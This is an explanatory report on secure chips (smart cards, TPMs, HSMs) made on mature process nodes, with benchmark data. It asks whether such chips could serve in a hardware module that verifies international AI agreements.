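# Smart cards, TPMs and hardware security modules as evidence that secure chips work on mature process nodes

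## What are these chips, and what is a process node?

Smart cards, trusted platform modules and hardware security modules are computers whose main task is to store a secret and compute with it without revealing it. The most familiar is the chip on a bank card, and others are in phones, passports, laptops and the machine rooms of banks. *Smart Card Shipments to Reach 8.46 Billion by 2030*, a market forecast from ABI Research, puts smart card shipments alone at 8.32 billion in 2025, including 4.08 billion SIM cards and 2.94 billion payment cards. Many of these chips come from production lines that the makers of the fastest processors moved on from fifteen or twenty years ago.

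The age of those lines also matters for how rival states could check that each is keeping an agreement on artificial intelligence. Some proposals would put a small device that both sides can rely on inside a data centre. Only a few firms can make the newest chips, so if an older process were good enough for the device, more states could make one at home, or at least have the expertise to examine one.

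### Secure elements, TPMs and HSMs

A secure element is a tamper-resistant microcontroller (a processor and its memory on one small chip) that stores cryptographic keys and computes with them. It can take the form of a SIM card, a smart card or a chip soldered into a phone, according to *Introduction to Secure Elements* (2018) from GlobalPlatform, the industry association that standardises how such chips manage their applications. When a customer pays with a bank card, the terminal sends the card the amount and a fresh random number, and the chip uses its key to compute a short code over them, which the bank can check. The key stays inside the chip, so a thief who records the exchange cannot make a second payment.

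The computer inside is tiny. Cambou's 2016 survey, *Enhancing Secure Elements*, describes a 32- to 64-bit processor, a separate circuit for cryptography, 10 to 30 kilobytes of working memory and 100 kilobytes to 1 megabyte of permanent memory. A phone with 8 gigabytes has several hundred thousand times as much working memory.

A trusted platform module, or TPM, sits on a computer's main board, where it holds keys and also a record of what software the machine started. While the computer boots, each program takes a fingerprint of the next one and passes that fingerprint to the TPM before it hands over control. The TPM mixes every new fingerprint into a running value:

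new value = H(old value ‖ fingerprint)

Here H is a hash function, explained in the next part, and ‖ means that the two items are joined end to end. Software can add to the running value but cannot set it to a number of its choice, so a machine that started with altered software ends up with a different value. Microsoft's *Trusted Platform Module Technology Overview* says the record can be used as evidence of how a system started and to restrict a key to machines that booted the correct software. Laptop disk encryption relies on the second use. If a thief starts a stolen laptop with a different operating system, the values do not match and the TPM does not release the disk key.

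The TPM cannot control the software. According to a 2008 summary by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specifications, the chip stores the measurements and other programs control the response. The treaty proposals divide the work in much the same way, with a chip that records and signs data and people elsewhere who judge it.

Microsoft uses the name TPM for either a dedicated chip or firmware. A firmware TPM runs on a larger processor, so it shares that processor's process node. Only dedicated TPMs can therefore be evidence about older processes.

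A hardware security module, or HSM, is the largest of these devices. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a physical computing device that safeguards and manages keys and does cryptographic processing. In practice it is a plug-in card or a whole appliance. *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) traces its history to military cipher machines and to the modules that encrypt bank customers' PINs at cash machines. When a customer types a PIN at another bank's machine, the PIN travels encrypted to the customer's own bank. The HSM there decrypts it inside its enclosure, checks it, and returns only "correct" or "incorrect", so the bank's programmers never see the PIN. Because an HSM has room for several processors and a protective shell, it is better evidence about enclosures and speed than about any particular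 manufacturing process.

### Four cryptographic jobs

Almost everything these devices do relies on a few computations. The four that recur below differ greatly in how much data they process.

Hashing turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte digest whether the input is a word or a film. Changing one bit of the input changes the digest completely, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. Hashing needs no secret key, but the circuit has to process every byte of the input.

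Bulk encryption scrambles data with a key so that only someone with the same key can read it. The standard method, AES, uses keys of 128 bits or more. It too has to process every byte of the data, which it does 16 bytes at a time.

The holder of a private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. Signing takes a lot of computation, so systems hash the message first and sign only the digest. According to Cambou, RSA, the older signature method, is several orders of magnitude slower than AES, and the alternatives based on elliptic curves need much less computation than RSA.

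Random number generation supplies keys and the one-time numbers that many signature methods require. These are small, often a few dozen bytes, but they must be unpredictable. As Cambou points out, a purely mathematical generator is not random to an attacker who has learned the method, so secure chips draw on physical noise.

SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, so hashing a one-gigabyte file means processing about 15.6 million blocks. Signing the file then takes only one signature, over the 32-byte hash. Hashing has to be fast but doesn't use the secret key, so the circuit that signs with the key can be slow. This makes it easier to build a fast device from modest technology. The hashing circuit still needs protection, because an attacker who could disturb it would obtain a valid signature on a false record.

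### The process node

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, named in the form of a length in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The leading manufacturers introduced the 130, 90, 65 and 40 nm nodes between about 2001 and 2008, and they now sell processes named 3 nm and 2 nm. Here, a mature node means one of about 40 to 130 nm. Chipmakers can use these nodes without the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the newest processes depend on and that only ASML of the Netherlands sells.

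The most direct change from one node to the next is density. If every dimension of a circuit shrinks in proportion to the label, its area shrinks with the square:

- 130 to 90 nm: (130/90)² ≈ 2.1 times as many circuits in the same area
- 90 to 65 nm: (90/65)² ≈ 1.9 times
- 65 to 40 nm: (65/40)² ≈ 2.6 times

Ideal scaling from 130 nm to 40 nm would shrink a circuit's area by a factor of about 10.6, so one square millimetre would become roughly a tenth of that. Real circuits shrink somewhat less because wires and contacts do not shrink in exact proportion. To compare designs across nodes, engineers often give circuit size in gate equivalents, the area of the circuit divided by the area of one simple logic gate on the same process.

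Smaller transistors also switch faster. Gate delay falls roughly in line with the node label, so logic at 40 nm can run up to about three times as fast as the same logic at 130 nm. A chip's clock speed also depends on how many gates a signal must cross in each clock cycle and on how much power the chip may draw. Intel sold 130 nm Pentium 4 processors with clocks above 3 GHz, so the designers of a slow chip on an old node may have had no reason to make it faster.

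Supply voltage has fallen much less, from about 1.2 volts at 130 nm to about 0.9 to 1.1 volts at 40 nm. Transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current when they are off, so designers could not lower the voltage in proportion to everything else. The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, and capacitance falls roughly with the node label. At 1.1 volts that gives (40/130) × (1.1/1.2)² ≈ 0.26, so the same computation uses about a quarter of the energy at 40 nm that it does at 130 nm.

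Working memory is made of ordinary transistors and shrinks along with the logic, but permanent memory is harder to shrink. Most secure elements keep their keys and programs in embedded flash, which is rewritable memory on the same die as the processor. A flash cell stores a bit as electric charge behind a thin insulating layer, and according to Cambou, the charge escapes if that layer is thinner than about 5 nm. Pushing charge through a layer that thick takes 10 to 18 volts, more than ten times what the chip's logic runs on, and transistors that can withstand such voltages are expensive to combine with dense logic. Embedded flash also adds about ten lithography masks (the stencils that pattern each layer) to the basic process. In 2016, Cambou doubted that embedded flash would remain the preferred choice for secure processors below 28 nm.

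The label is no longer a measurement. Until the 1990s it corresponded fairly well to either the length of a transistor's gate or half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires. Then manufacturers shortened the gates faster than other features, and on the fastest 130 nm chips the gates measured around 70 nm. Later, gates almost stopped shrinking, but the number in the name kept falling by about 30 per cent a generation because customers had come to read each step as a doubling of density. On processes now sold as 3 nm, neighbouring gates are roughly 50 nm apart. Even at 40 nm, two manufacturers' processes can differ in density and speed, so the label is only a rough guide to what a circuit can do.

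### A module beside an AI server

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with a treaty, from security features in AI chips to whistleblower programmes. They caution that many of the technologies involved do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested. One of the six is the network tap, a device that intercepts data on its way between machines. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya outlines a system built around such taps, which the example here follows.

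Suppose two states agree that only AI models on a shared list may serve users. State A, the host state, runs a data centre, and state B wants assurance that A is complying. A treaty verification module sits on the network cable that carries users' questions into one AI server and the model's answers out. The module copies the traffic, cuts the copy into pieces, hashes each piece, signs the resulting digest and sends only the signed digest to B. B cannot reconstruct the question or the answer from a digest, and A keeps the original data.

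Weeks later, B picks some of the digests at random, and A must supply the data behind them to isolated computers inside A's facility. If the data is missing or its hash does not match, A fails the check. If the hash matches, the computers run the declared model again on the recorded question and compare the result with the recorded answer.

The hash prevents A from replacing a record after the fact, and the signature prevents A from substituting its own digests. Because the records are chosen at random, B can learn a lot by checking very few. If a fraction f of A's records is false and B draws n of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, or about 95 per cent with one false record in a hundred and 300 draws. Cankaya relies on the same logic, since an inspector needs to catch a state only once to expose its secret cheating. The calculation assumes that all the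 traffic passes through the module. Sampling can't detect traffic on a second cable that goes around it, so the proposal treats guards, cameras and inspection of the wiring as a prerequisite.

The module also has to keep its signing key secret from the people who physically hold it. With that key, A could sign digests of conversations that never took place. The secure chip in a bank card is in a similar position, since the bank issues the card and someone else carries it. Cankaya would not rely on one chip that both sides trust, and prefers several devices from separate supply chains that check one another.

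### The inference from cards to treaties

The argument that existing chips show such a module to be feasible has four premises:

1. Secure chips exist on mature nodes, as ordinary products in large numbers.
2. They are fast enough for the work the module has to do.
3. They resist attack by someone who has the chip in hand.
4. The assurance that banks and governments draw from them carries over to states that distrust each other.

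If all four are true, a module made at 40 to 130 nm could serve a treaty, and states without access to the newest factories could help make it. Each premise is easier to accept for a bank card than for the module. A card handles a few hundred bytes per payment, while the module would have to hash all the traffic on a network link, which at 100 gigabits a second is 12.5 gigabytes every second. Cards might handle so little data because their makers needed no more, or because the node can't support more, and the two explanations have very different consequences for a treaty.

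A chip's resistance to attack depends just as much on who is attacking it. A thief with a stolen card can get into one account and has until the owner reports the loss. A host state could keep a module for years and practise on identical copies in a well-equipped laboratory, and a successful attack could help it hide an AI programme.

Assurance concerns people and institutions more than circuits. A bank chooses its card supplier, and both want the card to be secure, but parties to a treaty might have to accept a chip whose maker answers to the other side or to neither side. There are also few makers to choose from. According to ABI Research, NXP, STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Samsung together took 74 per cent of secure chip revenue in the first half of 2025. None of the four has its headquarters in the United States or China.

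## On which process nodes are secure chips made, and why?

Intel was selling 90 nm processors in 2004. In 2007, STMicroelectronics announced what it called the world's first 90 nm secure microcontroller, a SIM card chip named the ST21F384. According to Electronic Specifier's *90nm Secure Microcontroller from STMicroelectronics has Embedded Flash for Smart Cards*, the chip had a processor that typically ran at 21 MHz, 7 kilobytes of working memory and 384 kilobytes of flash, and it cost $0.45 each in orders of 100,000. Secure chips have continued to reach new process nodes later than fast processors.

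SecureIDNews' *Infineon unveils 65nm eFlash microcontroller* (2011) reports that Germany's Infineon released samples of a 65 nm chip family in November 2011 and planned to start with SIM cards. Infineon had developed the chips with TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Samsung, whose earlier products used an 80 nm flash process, then built a 45 nm smart card test chip and expected commercial samples in the second half of 2014, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Samsung develops 45nm embedded Flash memory chip*.

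The three large European makers reached 40 nm in bank cards and identity documents at about the same time. NXP (2018), in its October fact sheet *SmartMX3 P71D321*, presents the chip as the first 40 nm device for payment and identification. Infineon's 40 nm SLC3x series followed in 2019, covering everything from prepaid cards to cards with a fingerprint reader, according to Silicon Trust. Paultre (2019), in *STMicro’s Dual-Interface Secure MCU Serves Contactless Banking and e-ID Apps*, described STMicroelectronics' 40 nm ST31P450. STMicroelectronics makes the later ST31N600 on its own 40 nm process, according to CNX Software's *STMicro ST31N600 Arm SecurCore SC000 microcontroller includes biometric security, energy harvesting*.

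Some newer offerings use an older process. In March 2017, ten years after the 90 nm SIM chip, Microchip's subsidiary SST began offering 110 nm embedded flash to smart card designers. Its attraction is low production cost on 8-inch wafers, according to ELE Times' *SST's 3rd-Gen SuperFlash Non-Volatile Memory on 110nm CMOS* (2017).

A product's name does not reliably indicate its node. NXP released the P71D320, the first chip in its SmartMX3 family, in June 2017, according to Printed Electronics Now's *NXP unveils next generation security platform* (2017). If the P71D321 of 2018 was the first at 40 nm, the P71D320 was presumably made at 90 nm. This is consistent with the certification document for the N7021 VA, another chip with the P71 processor, in which NXP gives the node as 90 nm.

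### Trusted platform modules

Makers of discrete TPMs advertise functions and certificates but rarely mention the process node. Infineon builds its OPTIGA TPMs on its 16-bit and 32-bit security controllers, according to Mouser's distributor page, *Infineon Technologies OPTIGA™ TPM Security Solutions*. Infineon's *SLB 9672 TPM 2.0* (2024) lists algorithms, packages and temperature ranges for a current model, but the node does not seem to be public.

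STMicroelectronics' *STSAFE-TPM ST33TPHF2XSPI* describes a TPM that stores its data in flash and whose name begins with ST33. The distributor Eltron's page *ST33 Secure SC300 MCUs* gives 90 nm for the ST33 family. 90 nm is therefore a reasonable guess for the TPM, but only a guess, because STMicroelectronics' catalogue, *Secure hardware platforms*, contains several generations of ST33 chips.

Nuvoton of Taiwan also makes TPMs, but their process nodes do not appear to be public. It manufactures the first chip from OpenTitan, an open-source secure chip project that Google started with outside partners. One of the chip's interfaces has a TPM mode. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale, but did not give the node.

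TPMs are probably made on the same nodes as card chips because they are often the same hardware with different software. For example, NXP's P71 is also offered for use as a TPM, according to CardLogix.

The table collects the products. The years are those of announcement or publication, and a dash means that the source gives none.

| Product and maker | Node | Foundry | Use | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
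| ESF3 flash process, SST | 110 nm | not stated | smart cards, microcontrollers | 2017 | ELE Times |
| ST21F384, STMicroelectronics | 90 nm | own factories | SIM cards | 2007 | Electronic Specifier |
| SmartMX2 P40, NXP | 90 nm | not stated | payment and government cards | – | NXP's *Secure smart card controller* |
| N7021 VA, NXP | 90 nm | not stated | high-security smart cards | – | NXP |
| 65 nm flash family, Infineon | 65 nm | TSMC | SIM cards first | 2011 | SecureIDNews |
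| Smart card test chip, Samsung | 45 nm | Samsung | trial of the process | – | Silicon Semiconductor |
| SmartMX3 P71D321, NXP | 40 nm | not stated | payment and identity cards | 2018 | NXP |
| SLC3x, Infineon | 40 nm | not stated | payment and identity cards | 2019 | Silicon Trust |
| ST31P450, STMicroelectronics | 40 nm | not stated | bank cards | 2019 | Paultre |
| ST31N600, STMicroelectronics | 40 nm | own process | payment, identity, transport | – | CNX Software |
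| SLB 9672 TPM, Infineon | not public | not stated | computers | 2024 | Infineon |
| ST33TPHF2XSPI TPM, STMicroelectronics | not public, perhaps 90 nm | not stated | computers | – | STMicroelectronics |
| OpenTitan chip, Nuvoton | not public | not stated | Chromebooks | 2026 | Google |

### Why makers chose these nodes

Embedded flash is the main technical reason secure chips are made on mature nodes. Factories take years to add the high-voltage transistors and extra masks it needs to a finished logic process. The first flash-based secure chips came about four years after Intel's first processors at 90 nm, about six years after at 65 nm and nearly seven years after at 45 nm. The widening gap is consistent with flash getting harder to build as it shrinks, but weak demand for faster cards could also explain it.

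Card makers wanted flash mainly for commercial reasons. Older card chips keep their program in mask ROM, whose contents are fixed in the factory by the lithography pattern, so every new program needs a new mask. NXP's P40 still works this way, with up to 265 kilobytes of ROM and 13 to 72 kilobytes of rewritable memory. With flash, a card maker can stock blank chips and load each phone operator's software at the last step. Electronic Specifier lists lower mask costs and shorter lead times among the benefits of the ST21F384. A treaty verification module that ran one agreed program could store it in ROM and keep only keys and counters in rewritable memory, but its designers could not then fix a mistake in the program after manufacture.

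Cost is the other big reason. If a card chip measures 4 square millimetres, a 300 mm wafer, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, holds at most 17,700 of them. At $0.45 each, they bring in roughly $8,000, which has to cover making the wafer and testing and designing the chips. Wafers from the most advanced processes sell for well over $15,000. A newer process would pay for itself only if the chip shrank enough to offset the higher wafer price, and much of a card chip hardly shrinks.

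The contactless radio is one such part. A contactless card draws its power from the reader's field, which alternates at 13.56 MHz, and the card's antenna coil and the capacitor connected to it have to resonate at that frequency:

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

Here L is the inductance of the coil and C is the capacitance. A coil of 4 microhenries, a plausible value for a card, needs about 34 picofarads whether the chip containing the capacitor is made at 130 nm or 28 nm, because the size of the card and the frequency of the reader determine the inductance and capacitance.

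Sensors that detect abnormal voltage or temperature behave similarly. They compare two nearly equal electrical quantities, so random differences between supposedly identical transistors limit their accuracy. The spread of those differences is roughly A/√(W × L), where W and L are the transistor's width and length and A is a constant of the process. Halving the error therefore requires transistors with four times the area. A falls somewhat on newer processes, but much more slowly than logic density rises.

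Moving a chip to another process also adds the cost of recertification, because its layout and electrical behaviour change and a laboratory has to test it again. When Infineon moved its payment chip to 28 nm, it needed a new approval from EMVCo, the standards body of the payment card networks.

### Does the choice say anything about security?

Cost, memory and paperwork are enough to explain the choice of node, so the billions of cards made at 90 and 40 nm are not evidence that chips are easier to secure at those sizes. If anything, chip makers advertise smaller nodes as more secure. In the data sheet for its 90 nm P40, NXP credits the "advanced" process and its seven metal layers with better protection against reverse engineering and probing, since the extra layers make room for a dense mesh of shielding wires. Infineon makes a similar argument in *SECORA Pay on 28nm*, where a product manager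 writes that card makers on the newer node will be better prepared for new security requirements.

Both are sales texts, and neither reports a measurement, but they still rule out the idea that the market favors old nodes for security reasons. The products do show that at 90 and 40 nm, makers can fit a processor, cryptographic circuits, sensors and permanent memory on a chip cheap enough to put in a bank card. That is enough for the first premise of the argument from cards to treaties, which is that secure chips exist on mature nodes as ordinary products.

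The security logic itself does not require an old process either. *Open Se Cura*, a paper on an auditable security design, reports measurements of selected OpenTitan components in working 16 nm silicon.

### The move to 28 and 22 nm

Infineon introduced the SLC26P in November 2022, years after other chips had started using 28 nm. Infineon (2022) called it the first smart card chip on that node and again had TSMC as its partner. The stated reasons include better performance and energy use, but also that factories at 90, 65 and 40 nm could not keep up with demand for security chips. Flaherty, in *Infineon moves smartcard chip to 28nm to tackle shortages*, adds that chips for cars were competing for the same production lines.

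The shortage should matter little to a treaty that relies on old factories, because the treaty would need few wafers. One million verification modules, each with a 25 square millimetre chip, would take about 350 wafers of 300 mm before losses, while a large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month.

Infineon has since built a range of 28 nm chips called TEGRION, which it announced in July 2023 for uses from smart homes to payment and identity (Infineon, 2023). Chips for government identity documents and transport tickets followed within months, according to Silicon Trust's *Infineon unveils new TEGRION security controllers* (2023). MarkLines' *Infineon launches TEGRION SLI22 automotive security controller with post-quantum cryptography* reports an automotive version with post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Other makers have moved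 in smaller steps. STMicroelectronics' catalogue includes two card chips with 34 nm flash, the ST31R320 and ST31R480.

The 28 nm process is just outside the range of 40 to 130 nm. Like those older processes, it does not need extreme-ultraviolet lithography, so moving to it does not restrict the production of secure chips to the two or three most advanced manufacturers. However, new bank cards will increasingly provide evidence about a process that fewer countries have than 90 nm.

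22 nm may be the smallest node so far on which a complete secure element has undergone security testing. Tiempo Secure, a French company that sells secure element designs for other companies' chips, implemented its TESIC design on the foundry GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process. The design passed an assessment by the testing laboratory SERMA, according to EEJournal's *Tiempo Secure’s TESIC RISC-V IP Secure Element successfully characterized on GlobalFoundries’ 22FDX* (2024). The announcement concerns a design ready for licensing, so it is weaker evidence than a chip sold in the millions.

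Tiempo's design uses magnetic memory (MRAM) instead of flash. MRAM stores a bit as the direction of magnetisation in a thin layer. The rival technology, resistive memory (RRAM), stores it as high or low resistance in a thin film that a voltage pulse can switch. Manufacturers can place both kinds of cell among the metal wires above the transistors, and both switch at much lower voltages than flash, so the logic underneath can stay close to the standard process. This removes most of the difficulty that Cambou described.

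OpenTitan states most clearly that flash keeps secure chips on older processes. Its first chip has two flash banks of 512 kilobytes each. The second generation, still in development, is planned to replace both the flash and the fuses that hold permanent settings with 2 megabytes of resistive memory, in order to support "recent silicon technologies". The designers also want much better support for post-quantum cryptography, which takes more memory. A signature under the largest version of the new standard ML-DSA is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature.

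Embedded flash is still in use in 2026. It is in the OpenTitan chips that went on sale this year in Chromebooks and in the ST33K family, for which STMicroelectronics (2026) issued a revised data brief in May. STMicroelectronics offers post-quantum algorithms for the ST33K as a software library, so the new cryptography does not by itself force a maker to give up flash. Infineon did not name the type of permanent memory in the SLC26P in its 2022 announcement, so that chip is not evidence for or against flash working well at 28 nm.

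### What HSMs are built from

A hardware security module is closer to a small server than to a smart card chip. IBM's 4769, used for tasks such as processing financial transactions, is a plug-in card made of two circuit boards. Its main chip, Capri, is a custom design with one PowerPC 405 processor and two PowerPC 470 processors, according to IBM's security policy (2023). The card runs IBM's cryptographic application on a special version of Linux. Two layers of start-up code test the hardware and control which software may load. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet* describes the successor, offered in z16 mainframes, as another card with an IBM-designed chip.

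IBM does not appear to have published the process node of either chip, and knowing it would tell us little about what mature nodes can do. IBM sells these cards in far smaller numbers than SIM cards and at far higher prices, so the pressure that kept card chips at 90 nm hardly applies, and IBM could afford a newer process. HSMs should therefore not be counted among the secure chips on mature nodes.

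The IBM hardware security module is useful to a designer because its protective shell encloses all the electronics, so the processor and the permanent memory can be separate chips. A treaty verification module with a similar shell could combine a plain logic chip, made on whichever process the parties preferred, with an ordinary flash chip. No factory would have to develop embedded flash for it. The drawback is that the secrets would depend on the shell and on a battery that keeps the tamper sensors running while the power is off.

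## How fast are the chips on sale, and what limits them?

A 40 nm smart card chip can produce about 30 elliptic-curve signatures a second, which is enough for a shop till. The same chip hashes only about 30 kilobytes a second, so a one-gigabyte file would take it more than nine hours. A treaty verification module would have to hash far faster. The measurements mostly suggest that the makers' choices, not the process node, cause the slowness.

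### Smart cards

Chip makers publish few complete speed figures. Svenda, Kvasnovsky and colleagues (2022) point out in *JCAlgTest* that a maker may quote the raw speed of its encryption circuit and leave out the time for loading the key and moving data in and out. Their group at Masaryk University therefore measures cards with its own tool, which loads a small test program onto cards that run Java Card, a restricted version of Java for smart cards. A PC times the card's replies because Java Card gives programs no clock.

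The tool runs each test in two versions to exclude communication time. In the first, the card receives 256 bytes and does everything except the operation being measured, such as encryption. The second includes the operation, and the result is the difference between the two average times. If an operation takes less than about a millisecond, the program repeats it in a loop so that the total time exceeds the measurement error.

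Masaryk University's *Comparative table* lists the results, shown below in milliseconds. P-256 is a widely used elliptic curve with 256-bit keys. The RSA column gives times for the private-key operation, which the database lists as decryption. Signing uses the same calculation.

| Card | RSA-2048 private-key operation | P-256 signature | AES-128, 256 bytes | SHA-256, 256 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
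| NXP J2A080 | 644 | 142 | 92 | 60 |
| NXP J3H145 | 202 | 59 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| G+D SmartCafe 7.0 | 107 | 52 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| NXP P71D321 | 55 | 33 | 2.0 | 8.5 |

The P71D321 is the 40 nm chip from the previous part. The J3H145 uses NXP's P60 chip, which belongs to SmartMX2, the generation that NXP made at 90 nm. From the older card to the newer one, AES became five times as fast, RSA 3.7 times and P-256 signing 1.8 times, while SHA-256 improved by only 5 per cent. Going from 90 to 40 nm speeds up logic by a factor of about 2.25 at best, and all four operations would have sped up by about that much if the node had set the speed of these cards. NXP evidently redesigned some parts of the chip or its software and left hashing almost alone, which makes commercial sense because a payment involves very little hashing.

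The P71D321 runs AES 47 times as fast as the J2A080, the oldest card. Even a move from 130 to 40 nm makes logic only about three times as fast, so a newer process node can't explain most of this gap either.

Dedicated circuits are much faster than software on chips this small. The tool also times AES written as an ordinary Java Card program, without the chip's AES circuit. On the P71D321, that program takes 173 milliseconds to process one 16-byte block, about 1,400 times as long as the circuit takes. Part of the gap arises because the processor has to interpret a Java Card program step by step. Code written directly for the processor would be much faster. Still, a card may be too slow to use an algorithm if it has no circuit for it.

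The database contains negative times for four Infineon cards, including minus 1.2 seconds to generate a P-256 key pair on the SECORA ID X. Subtracting the overhead can produce a negative time when the overhead varies by more than the operation takes. The same card's 24 milliseconds for a P-256 signature looks plausible and would be faster than NXP's, but it's not safe to rely on when neighbouring columns contain errors that large.

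### TPMs and HSMs

The same university's *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) collected data from 78 TPM firmware versions by six makers. It timed each operation 1,000 times from the host computer, so the times include the trip to the chip and back. One complete run took tens of minutes on a typical firmware TPM and up to ten hours on a discrete one.

With so many versions, the study presents aggregated timings for only two operations, RSA-2048 key generation and P-256 signing, so it does not show how fast discrete TPMs hash or sign with RSA. Median times for a P-256 signature fall between roughly 10 milliseconds and half a second, about the same range as smart cards. RSA-2048 key generation takes seconds on discrete TPMs, as it does on cards (4.7 seconds on the P71D321), because the chip has to search for two large primes. The length of that search varies from run to run.

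The study's most useful result on nodes comes from Pluton, a security processor that Microsoft designed and AMD builds into some of its main processors. Svenda and colleagues tested it in two AMD models from 2022 and 2023, which TSMC makes at 6 nm or below, not on a mature node. With AMD's firmware, Pluton's fastest command, a request for random bytes, took about 135 milliseconds. AMD's earlier firmware TPMs took less than 3 milliseconds, and the 40 nm NXP card generates 256 random bytes in 1.3 milliseconds, excluding transfer time. Random bytes need hardly any computation, so nearly all of the 135 milliseconds must be overhead, which Svenda and colleagues suspect comes from data transfer and the way the firmware handles keys.

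The other Pluton chip ran Microsoft's firmware. It took 26 milliseconds to encrypt with AES, compared with 210 for AMD's version, but 2.1 seconds to generate an RSA-2048 key, about as long as discrete TPMs from Infineon and Nuvoton. So a security processor on one of the newest nodes can be as slow as one on an old node, and firmware alone may account for much of the difference in speed.

Hardware security modules are far faster. In their data sheets, makers advertise on the order of 10,000 RSA-2048 signatures a second for the largest network appliances, some 500 times the rate of the P71D321. These figures are usually for many requests running in parallel, and a single signature may still take several milliseconds. HSMs show how fast a secure device can be when it has mains power and room for many engines, but they are not evidence about mature nodes.

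### Where the time goes

The time for one command has three parts:

total time = transfer + processor overhead + engine time

Transfer is the time the data spends on the wire or radio link. Processor overhead is the work the chip's small general-purpose processor does around the cryptography, such as interpreting the command, checking permissions, loading the key and copying data. The engine is the dedicated cryptographic circuit.

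The cryptographic engine usually accounts for most of the time a signature takes. Suppose a contactless card receives a 32-byte digest and returns a 64-byte signature, with perhaps 25 bytes of headers and checksums. At 424 kilobits a second, the 121 bytes take about 2.3 milliseconds to transfer. The P71D321 needs 33 milliseconds to sign, so a faster link would barely help.

With a lot of data the balance reverses. The reader's field alternates 13.56 million times a second, and at 424 kilobits a second one bit lasts for 32 of those cycles. One megabyte then needs

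8,000,000 bits / 424,000 bits per second ≈ 19 seconds

and nothing inside the chip can shorten that. The P71D321 would add about 8 seconds for AES-128 or 33 seconds for SHA-256. The radio link is therefore the larger cost for encryption, but this card's hashing is slower than even the radio.

A TPM on a computer's main board has a better link, though not a fast one. On a serial bus that carries one bit per clock cycle at 33 MHz, one gigabyte needs

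8,000,000,000 bits / 33,000,000 bits per second ≈ 242 seconds

The bus protocol splits the data into transfers of at most 64 bytes and adds a 4-byte header to each, which raises the minimum time to about 258 seconds. Even if hashing took no time, the TPM would process less than 4 megabytes a second. The bus was not designed for bulk data, because a computer sends the TPM only short fingerprints of its software at startup.

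The P71D321 probably spends most of its encryption time on software run by its processor and on protective checks, rather than in its AES engine. Loading an AES-128 key takes 3.5 milliseconds, and encrypting 256 bytes with it takes another 1.95 milliseconds. An engine that needed 72 cycles for each 16-byte block, as OpenTitan's does, would encrypt those 256 bytes in 0.023 milliseconds at 50 MHz, the top of the usual range for card clocks. NXP's engine may differ from OpenTitan's, but it would have to be about eighty times slower to account for the full 1.95 milliseconds.

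Permanent memory is also slow. The same card takes 0.17 milliseconds to copy 256 bytes within its working memory and 5.9 milliseconds to copy them within its permanent memory. A module that updated a stored counter with every signature would add a similar delay each time.

### Inside OpenTitan

NXP and Infineon do not publish their circuits, but OpenTitan does, so its designs show in detail how a secure chip processes data. Its Earl Grey chip has a 32-bit processor named Ibex and 128 kilobytes of working memory. It also has separate engines for AES, SHA-256 and SHA-3, and a programmable one for the large-number arithmetic in RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The processor side runs at 100 MHz and the peripherals at 24 MHz.

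Its SHA-256 engine processes a 64-byte block in 80 cycles, or 1.25 cycles per byte. At 100 MHz that is 80 megabytes a second. This is more than 2,500 times the speed of the 40 nm NXP card, although the clock is only two to five times as fast as a typical card's. AES-256 takes 72 cycles per 16-byte block, or 22 megabytes a second at the same clock speed.

Those are the speeds of the engines alone. In *Assessing the Performance of OpenTitan as Cryptographic Accelerator in Secure Open-Hardware System-on-Chips*, Parisi, Musa and colleagues (2024) tested how much of that speed a user would get. They placed the OpenTitan design inside a larger chip with its own main processor and memory, and ran it in a simulator that reproduces every clock cycle. The results are accurate to the cycle for that design, but were not measured on a physical chip. The table shows the best speeds in cycles per byte and,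 for a 100 MHz clock, in megabytes a second.

| | Engine alone | Data in OpenTitan's private memory | Data in the chip's main memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, cycles per byte | 1.25 | 3.41 | 7.88 |
| SHA-256, megabytes a second at 100 MHz | 80 | 29 | 13 |
| AES-256, cycles per byte | 4.5 | 7.36 | 16.23 |
| AES-256, megabytes a second at 100 MHz | 22 | 14 | 6 |

In the worst case, the SHA-256 engine reaches only 16 per cent of its potential speed, because the Ibex processor has to copy all the data to it four bytes at a time. A 64-byte block takes 16 copies, each needing at least 5 cycles to read from private memory and 5 to write, so copying a block takes at least 160 cycles, compared with 80 for hashing it. Reading from main memory takes at least 23 cycles, which raises the copying time to at least 448. When Parisi and colleagues labelled every instruction in a 4-kilobyte run, memory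 access accounted for at least 93 per cent of the cycles, and waiting for the engine for less than 4 per cent.

Using the engines was still worthwhile. Hashing ran 11 times as fast as software on the larger chip's main processor, and AES 12.5 times.

In a follow-up, *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, Ciani, Parisi and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the bottleneck. They cut the delay in the chip's internal connections from about six cycles per access to about two. They also added a direct memory access unit, which copies data without the processor's help, and a fast buffer for it to fill. SHA-256 ran up to 2.7 times as fast as on the unmodified design, and AES up to 1.6 times as fast.

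Ciani and colleagues laid out their version for a 22 nm process with a target clock of 500 MHz, which does not show how fast chips at 40 to 130 nm can run. But the bottleneck is clock cycles that the processor wastes, so it would appear on any node, as would most of the benefit of removing it.

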